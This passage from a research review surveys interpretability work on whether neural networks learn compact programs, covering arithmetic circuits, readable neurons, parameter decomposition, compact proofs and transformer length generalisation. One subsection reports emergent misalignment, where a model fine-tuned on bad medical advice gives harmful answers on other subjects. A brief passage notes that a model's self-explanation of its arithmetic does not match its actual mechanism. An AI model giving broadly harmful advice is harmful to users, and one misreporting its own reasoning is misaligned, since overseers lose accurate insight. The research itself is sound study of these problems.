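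Much of this work began with InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined which images activate each neuron and followed the weights from one layer to the next. As *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts, they traced a detector for dog heads back to detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and a detector for cars back to those for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. These circuits fit Furman's definition of a program because they combine and reuse small pieces.

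Other neurons were harder to explain, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If this is right, individual neurons are the wrong parts to study.

### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a useful test because a short program can do it and researchers can check every answer. The main studies used models from 2021 to 2024 that had to answer without writing out steps. They show how those models compute, but they don't show what current models can do.

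Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the output of one component with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if this swap moved the model towards the second prompt's answer. They found a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and later layers of neurons that produce the answer. When they set everything else to its average value, these parts preserved 96% of the model's score for the right answer.

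About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough. Many follow a rule a person can recognise. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others are active when the first number is even. Each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and together they favour 158. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. On prompts where a given type of rule applies, switching off all the neurons of that type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which is neither an algorithm nor a memorised table. They acknowledge that people chose the types of rule, so the 91% partly depends on which patterns people find natural.

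In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the same skill as an algorithm. They studied three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models place each number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a line that represents its size. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 94 share a position, so that circle represents the last digit. Together, the circles and line form a kind of helix. The models copy the helix positions of both numbers to the end of the prompt, form the position of the sum, and turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this with the Clock, the method of adding angles from the work on modular addition.

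Researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, a sum with a wrong first number, then replacing the model's internal state for that number with the helix position of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 86% as much as inserting the full internal state did. A polynomial with the same number of terms managed 37%. But the researchers could not find the central step of the proposed algorithm, which turns the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

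Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a second model that imitates the first with features that are easier to interpret, then traced how those features affect one another. One path estimates the sum as about 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its reply describes the standard method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues give no overall figure for arithmetic, but report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

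### An algorithm that is not short

These accounts are probably more compatible than they look. Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, including GPT-J. A neuron that is active for even numbers could be using the circle with period 2, and a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be using the line and the circle with period 100. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the exact path needs only the last digit, while the approximate path needs only the size. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether this counts as one algorithm or many rules depends partly on the level of detail of the description.

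The helix account is not necessarily short. With only 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, or 1%, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons with a formula containing 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 in total. A table of all 10,000 sums takes about 76,000 bits. Even at one bit per number, the formulas would be longer than the table, and they recover only about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Much shorter descriptions may exist, because many neurons follow similar patterns and are probably used for other tasks too. But researchers can clearly find a structure that resembles an algorithm without finding a short description of it.

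Noise may be one reason for the extra length. A model could add two numbers just by adding their positions along the line, but preliminary results from Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate this way because its positions on the line are imprecise. Circles make small differences easier to detect.

Later studies suggest that the method also depends on how the model receives numbers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long number may take several. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch with numbers split into several tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and circles form. When each number is a single token, whether circles form depends on the training algorithm. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that solves a separate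 problem for each circle. For 6 + 8, it computes 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, and the circles together represent 14.

Errors can also show how a model calculates. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier findings that language models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and that wrong answers to ten-digit sums are often off by one because noise pushes a carry across a digit boundary. An imprecise calculation would be more likely than a lookup table to produce such errors.

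### Good predictions from the wrong rule

If a network finds a short program for its data, the program might be the law that generated them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The orbits followed Newton's law of gravitation, a short formula in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately. To see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula they found made no physical sense, and different samples of simulated systems led to different formulas.

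This result is evidence that the network did not use Newton's law, but it could still have used another short program. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a program can extend an ellipse without calculating any forces. But the changing formulas suggest that the network had no single representation from which the force was easy to calculate. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it relied on rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but not for related tasks.

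A transformer's fixed number of layers also prevents it from running some short programs on long inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a system has a fixed number of possible states and each input symbol changes the state by a fixed rule. The shortest program is usually a loop that applies the rule once per symbol, but an ordinary transformer with ten layers cannot apply a rule 1,000 times in sequence. Because each symbol acts as a function from old states to new ones, the network can instead combine the functions for neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 symbols in ten rounds.

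Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that such shortcuts always exist with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, and that a fixed number of layers is enough for many of these systems. In their experiments, ordinary training found shortcuts that were often accurate on sequences like those in training but brittle on others. For parity, a network can count the 1s and then determine whether the count is odd, but it may fail on counts that were rare in training, whereas a loop that flips one bit would not. The shortcuts are still algorithms, and much more compact than lists of answers. They are another case in which a small circuit and a short program make different predictions out-of-distribution.

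### Neat and messy versions of one function

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that compute almost the same function by different mechanisms. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so it draws a single picture. Each neuron's responses to all possible inputs also form a picture, so researchers can see everything the neuron does.

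Kumar and colleagues compared networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose their favourites among random variations of a picture, with networks they trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, the neurons show meaningful parts and symmetries, and changing one weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained version, fragments of the skull are spread across many neurons, and changing a weight tends to distort the picture in ways that have little to do with its parts. They call this a fractured entangled representation.

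The experiment shows that gradient descent can miss a neat mechanism even when one exists. But each network had to reproduce only one picture and did not have to generalise, so there was less reason for training to favour reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models have the same problem, but this experiment cannot establish that.

Researchers can also force training towards small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part the model did not need. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that remained for this task has one neuron that detects quotation marks, another that distinguishes single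 from double ones, and an attention head that copies this information to the end of the text.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. So ordinary training either does not produce such small mechanisms or stores them in a form that this method of removing parts cannot isolate. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. Small circuits were not always correct. One tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would make errors on long texts.

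### Readable neurons

Until recently, most researchers tried to untangle networks with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate the original network's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the neurons themselves are mostly understandable. Cammarata helped find the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

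Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, while in the new version 99–100% were easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

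These percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one concept that grew related branches. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mix concepts, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata also warns that the figures depend on thresholds and are only a rough guide.

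Two technical studies give the claim firmer support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested whether they could predict the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still contribute the same thing in unrelated contexts. One adds the name John both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the authorship of the fourth Gospel.

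A program with readable parts can still be very long. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of one model's neurons and raise the loss by only 2.9%. This sounds like a small mechanism, but the remaining share of a large model is still a lot of neurons. Using the same limit on the loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token. In four families of models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

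| Model family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Cammarata observed that larger models learn narrower neurons, which fits these figures. A small InceptionV1 has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles a growing collection of specialised rules more than a search for shorter programs. It is still compatible with minimum description length, which favours a longer model when the extra detail improves enough predictions. Ordinary text contains many facts, and even the shortest program that predicts it well must store them.

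### A general change instead of a narrow one

Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a small set of new examples, tests more directly which solutions training tends to produce. A language model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice often starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why the model does not learn to give bad advice only about medicine.

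Training with a penalty on any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects produced this narrow solution. For a given size of change to the weights, the general solution fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one, and small disturbances to the weights harmed it less. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow model moved towards the general solution.

According to the theories based on weight norm and degeneracy, simple solutions are efficient and tolerate small changes. Here the more general rule has both advantages. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice if the question is about medicine", as long as the model already has a concept of harmful advice. This matches Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal to measure program length relative to what a learner already has. Shone and Dunlap also report, in Part 2 of their study, that fine-tuning reuses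 functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

The researchers studied a small change to an existing model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the original training found a compact program. But they used a language model and an ordinary training method, and they could compare two solutions that both fit the data.

### The microprocessor argument

Furman expects most networks to look disorderly even if they run compact programs, because researchers may be examining them at the wrong level. Furman adapts the argument from Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early video games. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, some of the losses stopped only one of three games from running. Each of these transistors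 performs a basic operation that many programs could use and is not specifically for that game, so the method did not reveal the program.

Recent work supports the part of this argument about tools. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now judges, using newer tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The network is the same, so the improvement must come from the tools and the standard of judgement.

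But the analogy does not make it any more likely that a neural network contains a compact program. Jonas and Kording already knew that the chip ran programs, whereas whether neural networks do is the question at issue. The chip's transistors would also have looked just as disorderly if its program had looked up every answer in an enormous table.

Furman also writes that neurons with several apparent meanings are "the expected signature" of a program that is not organised by neurons. If Cammarata is right, that expectation was wrong, but readable neurons that combine into circuits would also seem to support Furman's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is compatible with both kinds of neuron, neither kind can be strong evidence for it.

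Evidence against Furman's view would have to come from tests that do not depend on the level at which the network is described. The Picbreeder comparison comes close, because we can see what every neuron does and compare the trained network with a neater one. Furman could still reply that the trained network's order lies in combinations of neurons, but that reply is less convincing if changing the weights never changes just one meaningful part of the picture.

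A better test is whether a network reuses its parts. A compact program has one routine for a step that many tasks need, so retraining or damaging that routine in one context should affect the others too, however the weights encode it. The orbit experiment tested for this kind of transfer and did not find it, while the fine-tuning experiment found it to an undesirable extent. If networks that generalise well repeatedly failed such tests, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, even if their neurons were easy to interpret.

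The evidence on reuse in arithmetic is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 are also active in text that is not an explicit sum, such as when the model works out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, instead of a separate method for each cycle. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the attention connections that carry numbers in a plain sum are not enough for word problems or code. Those formats may need extra components only to find the numbers, in which case the addition could still be shared.

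## Measuring the length of an explanation of a network

A rough count of numbers was enough to compare the formulas for GPT-J's neurons with a table of sums. Some researchers have built methods that search for short explanations or score explanations by length. Different methods measure the description of a network's activity on one input, the computing time needed to check a proof about the network, or the code that can replace the network.

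### Why the sparsest dictionary is not the shortest description

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce a network's activity accurately with as few active features as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, instead treat the autoencoder as a code. A sender lists the active features and their strengths, and a receiver who has the full dictionary of features adds them up to reconstruct the activity. At a given accuracy, the best autoencoder needs the fewest bits.

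Suppose the activity depends on four properties of the input, each with 16 possible values. One dictionary could have a feature for each of the 65,536 combinations, so that only one is ever active. Another could have a feature for each value of each property. If a feature consists of 768 numbers of 8 bits each, and we ignore the strengths, the costs are as follows:

| Dictionary | Features | Active per input | Bits for the dictionary | Bits per input |
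|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per combination | 65,536 | 1 | 403 million | 16 |
| One feature per value | 64 | 4 | 0.39 million | 24 |

The sparser dictionary gives a shorter total only after about 50 million inputs. If the sender instead gives the value of each property in a fixed order, the second dictionary also uses only 16 bits per input, and the sparser one never gives a shorter total.

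Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST. The shortest descriptions used features for substantial line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments of strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately. Without this requirement, a compressed file could count as an excellent explanation, although nobody can interpret its bits one at a time.

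### Splitting the weights into parts

Features describe the results of a computation, but not how the weights produce them. Parameter decomposition applies description length to the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write a trained network's weights as a sum of parts, each of which can include connections from several layers. The network should need only a few parts for any one input, and each part should be simple.

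They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one is a single column multiplied by a single row, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. If there are C parts, the description length for one input is

Σ (log₂ C + α × rank).

The sum runs over the active parts. Specifying which part is active takes log₂ C bits, and α sets the number of bits per unit of rank.

Suppose a network has 1,024 parts of rank one, α is 8 bits, and an input uses five parts. Identifying each active part takes 10 bits and giving its value takes 8, so the description takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits. Giving an 8-bit value for each of the 1,024 parts would take 8,192 bits.

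The formula also determines when two parts should count as one. Two separate parts take 36 bits when both are active and 18 when only one is. A merged part has rank two and takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits whenever either is needed. Merging therefore uses fewer bits on average if both are active on more than about 44% of the inputs where at least one is. A higher α raises this threshold, so the choice of α affects how many mechanisms the method finds.

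Gradient descent cannot minimise this formula directly, because the number of active parts and their ranks change in jumps. Braun and colleagues therefore estimated how much each part affected the output, kept only those with the largest effects, and trained those to reproduce the original output. A separate penalty favoured low rank. They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network had 50 neurons and approximated 100 simple functions, each of a different input. The method found a part for each function, although some parts also helped compute a second function.

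This first method needed as much memory for each part as for the whole network, and it worked only if the researchers chose the number of active parts well. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) solved the memory problem by splitting each weight matrix into parts of rank one. They also trained small networks to predict how important each part is for a given input. During training, the method shrinks the unimportant parts by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier test networks and in two harder ones.

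### A language model in ten thousand parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 weight matrices into rank-one parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these, about 2%, for each token. Listing those 205 takes about 2,700 bits, at log₂ 9,972 ≈ 13.3 bits each. Since their order doesn't matter, an ideal code for sets of this size would need only about 1,400 bits.

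These figures cover only the list of active parts. Writing down the parts themselves also takes 1,536 numbers for each part in an attention matrix and 3,840 for each part in the other matrices.

| What we write down | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| The 24 original matrices | 28 million |
| All 9,972 parts in use | 15 to 38 million |
| The 205 parts for an average token | 0.3 to 0.8 million |

The decomposition greatly shortens the description of what the model does on one token, but the full list of parts may be no shorter than the original weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues group related parts, their description-length formula leaves out the length of the dictionary, because the dictionary is described only once and its length becomes negligible over enough data. That makes sense for understanding individual predictions. But the dictionary's length matters most for whether training finds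 a short program, because it corresponds to the length of the program, while the shorter description per token corresponds to the steps the program carries out on one input.

Ignoring the dictionary also allows a useless solution, with a separate part for every training example that reproduces the model's output on that example and is inactive on all others. Only one part would be active on each example, but the parts would form a lookup table unrelated to the model's mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is wholly or partly removed. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving in some of the other examples' parts would disrupt the output.

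Nobody can test every combination, so the decomposition was trained against an optimiser that looks for the most harmful ones. The result is only partly robust. The divergence between the altered and original outputs, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.83 with 20 optimisation steps and 40.2 with 320, when the outputs had almost nothing in common. Nobody yet knows how much robustness is enough. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because inactive parts add small errors that normally cancel out, and an optimiser can remove just those that push the output one way.

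The active parts also do not fully reproduce the model's performance. Keeping only the parts that the method identifies as necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. The decomposition therefore misses much of what the model learned later, which may include many details that are hard to describe briefly.

The parts seldom split when the method may use more of them, which is an advantage over feature dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation in a layer. In one type of transcoder, 57% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000. For their method, the figure was 2.7% after an eightfold increase in the number of available parts. They acknowledge that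 a short description of the weights used is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. There is still no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Another test of an explanation is whether it makes a statement about the network easier to prove. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) aims for the tightest possible guarantee with the least possible computation. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be useless, such as "at least 0%".

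Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that return the largest number in a list. Four whole numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 16.8 million lists. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works.

A shorter proof can use the fact that the network's attention favours larger numbers and that the network copies the number it attends to most. The network produces its answer at the last position, so the attention also depends on the last number. The proof therefore only needs to check how strongly attention favours the larger number in each pair, for each possible last number. There are 2,016 pairs and 64 last numbers, which gives about 129,000 combinations. But the proof no longer examines whole lists, so it has to use the worst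 case for how the remaining numbers affect the answer, which makes the guarantee weaker.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees, but more faithful explanations gave tighter ones, so the tightness of the guarantee can be used to score the explanation.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose a proof replaces a complicated matrix with a simpler one, which leaves 100 errors of size 0.1 in a score. If their signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10. A nearly correct explanation can therefore give a poor guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing strict proofs with estimates for typical cases, but this would give up the certainty that makes the method attractive. The networks they studied also had only one layer,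 with attention but no ReLU units.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, 2024) gives a way to describe the ReLU units in modular addition networks without checking every possible input. In networks that use the Pizza method, each unit contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area that gives the answer. Adding up the areas takes much less computation than running the units on every pair of numbers, and mathematicians know how to bound the error of such approximations.

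Wu and colleagues also used compact proofs to derive guarantees for networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs distinguished between explanations that had each seemed well supported. Compact proofs are a stricter test of an explanation than correlations between a network's activity and a proposed algorithm.

However, the length of these proofs is measured in computing time, not in bits. The instruction "try every input" is very short, but it leads to a very long proof. A compact proof is good evidence that an explanation captures useful structure, but it does not show that the network's program is short.

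### Turning networks into code

If researchers can convert a network into code, they can measure the code's length directly. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically converted small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. They looked for the simplest network that could learn a task. If its internal states fell into separate groups or formed a regular grid, they replaced the states with bits or whole numbers. They could then describe the network with a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. They searched for a short formula that reproduced the table and wrote the formula in Python.

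For example, a network that adds two binary numbers by reading the digits from right to left needs to remember only whether to carry a one. A table of what it does at each step has eight rows, for two possible carries and four pairs of digits. A short formula replaces the table. It adds the two digits and the carry, outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries a one if the total is at least 2.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network could learn. GPT-4, which worked from examples of the tasks instead of from the networks, solved 30 but failed 13 that the method solved. These results show that training can produce a network equivalent to a short program. But the researchers chose simple tasks and searched for small networks, so the results are weak evidence about whether a large network would find such a program by itself.

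Work on transformers uses RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its basic operations correspond to the components of a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) recounts that David Lindner and colleagues built a compiler, Tracr, that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Dan Friedman and colleagues instead trained transformers with restrictions that guarantee they can be translated into readable code.

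Tracr compiles known programs into transformer weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used it to create many pairs of programs and weights, then trained another network to recover the program from the weights. That network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers computed the same function as the original. But compiled weights have an unusually simple form, so a method that works on them may fail on trained weights. Compiled transformers also often have more layers than the program needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

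*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from ordinary trained transformers without such restrictions, in this case small versions of GPT-2 trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. The method often recovered a short, readable program, especially from networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. This is more relevant to Furman's hypothesis than the work on compiled networks, because gradient descent set the weights. However, short programs exist for these tasks, and the results do not show that similar code could replace a model trained on ordinary text.

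### Several explanations of one network

All these methods could find a short explanation and miss another that fits equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with simple logical functions, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Researchers can either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the tests for matching the network's internal causes and effects, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

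A network with two ReLU units shows how this can happen. It takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| a and b | First unit: ReLU(a + b) | Second unit: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output: first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can describe this network with logic. The first unit is active if at least one bit is 1, the second is active if both are 1, and the output means "at least one but not both". We can also describe it as binary addition, where the first unit holds the sum, the second holds the carry, and the output is the last digit of the sum. Both descriptions are correct for every input and give each unit a role.

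Length alone does not decide between the explanations, because which one is shortest depends on the language. The logical description is shorter in a language built around "and", "or" and "not", and the arithmetical one may be shorter in a language with addition and carrying. The invariance theorem does not help with explanations this small. In a language that can test directly whether two bits differ, "a differs from b" is shorter than either, but it describes only the function and leaves out both units. Comparing lengths therefore requires fixing both the language and the level of detail.

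Even with both fixed, many explanations can be about equally short. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition of the language model from different random starting points, they got noticeably different parts. The two vectors that make up each part had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest matches from another run, where 1 means the same direction and untrained vectors score about 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored up to 0.81, but consistency alone does not make an explanation faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the degeneracy of networks may allow many equally good decompositions, with no single correct set of mechanisms.

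This is a serious problem for the claim that a network uses one particular algorithm rather than another, but a less serious one for the claim that its mechanism is compact. One short explanation that reproduces the mechanism in enough detail puts an upper limit on the mechanism's description length, even if many other explanations exist.

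## Tests on tasks whose short program is known

If networks generalise because they find short programs, we should be able to predict whether a network will learn a task properly by looking at the task's shortest program. We can write down that program for tasks such as counting or copying, but not for recognising photographs. The usual test is length generalisation, in which researchers train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones, where memorised answers don't help.

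### A programming language for transformers

RASP, a language some researchers use to translate transformers into code, allows only what a transformer can do in one pass. A program can change each symbol separately, and it can make each position select earlier positions that pass some test and combine their values, as attention does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

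*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses a restricted version of RASP called RASP-L, in which each line needs at most one layer. A program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Weights that can do such arithmetic for inputs of 20 symbols may not work for inputs of 50.

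They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- The task has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them.

This is based on a simple model in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. The model resembles Solomonoff induction, but with a transformer in place of the universal computer.

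### Copying and parity

Copying a sequence takes one instruction in most programming languages, but in RASP-L, whether it is that simple depends on whether symbols repeat. If a model is copying "a c d b" and has written "a c", it can find the c in the original and write the symbol after it, d. This works at any length. But if the sequence is "a a b a" and the model has just written an a, the original contains several a's. The model would have to work out which position it has reached, and RASP-L does not allow that. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied sequences of 50 perfectly. Models trained on sequences with only two symbols, which have to repeat, failed on longer sequences.

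RASP-L does not allow the loop that solves parity, and the alternative, counting the 1s, is the brittle shortcut that Liu, Ash and colleagues described. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on parity was no better than chance when inputs were only five symbols longer than those in training.

They then changed the format of the task so that it does have a short program. Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer carry out a loop, so they labelled each bit with a letter and trained the model to write the label of every 1, followed by the running parity. For the bits 0 0 1 1 0, labelled a to e, it writes "+ c − d +", where + means even and − means odd. With this format, every model trained on inputs of up to 40 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs.

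| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Copying different symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Finding the most common symbol | Yes | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying two repeated symbols | None found | Various | Failure |
| Parity | None found | Various | Chance |
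| Parity with written steps | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |

Written steps do not always help. A short program can find the most common symbol, but no short program produces the written steps that Zhou and colleagues tried for this task, and those steps made the results worse. The benefit of written steps for parity therefore doesn't come just from the extra computation.

The data also matter, since models that learned to count from sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. Addition is a harder case for the conjecture. It has a RASP-L program if each digit is labelled, but the program is long, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. Models failed on longer chains of carries when trained on random sums, but succeeded when the training sums had chains of many different lengths. The conjecture requires diverse training data, so it is consistent with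 this result. But nobody can calculate in advance how much diversity is enough, so the conjecture is hard to test, because a failure can be blamed on the data afterwards.

### The architecture's own language

Another experiment compares program length in RASP-L with polynomial degree, a more general measure of simplicity. A transformer was trained to detect whether 20 bits were all 1s, using examples in which the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits these examples ignores the last five bits, since they never change. But the transformer was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out five positions would take more. Zhou and colleagues add that plain networks without attention do not behave this way.

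RASP-L is not a fully independent measure of program length, because its designers added the restrictions to exclude programs that are hard for transformers to learn. They could not write a short program for the tasks marked "none found", but one may still exist, as no practical method can find the shortest program. The change of format for parity is better evidence, because it changes the program but not the language.

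*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the program by chance, but a large one with random weights would mix many computations chaotically until one emerged that was worth improving. Comparing finished programs leaves out this early stage of training.

Changing the architecture changes which tasks a network generalises on. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) tests transformers that repeat the same layers as many times as an input requires. Copying, parity and addition all have short programs if a RASP-L step can be repeated, and the looped networks generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives. Parity is thus simple for a looped transformer and hard for an ordinary one, although its Kolmogorov complexity is the same for both. These results support a bias towards short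 descriptions, with length measured in a language specific to the architecture. To predict which tasks a network will generalise on, we have to know what its architecture does easily, and a general theory of program length does not provide that.

### From the conjecture to theorems

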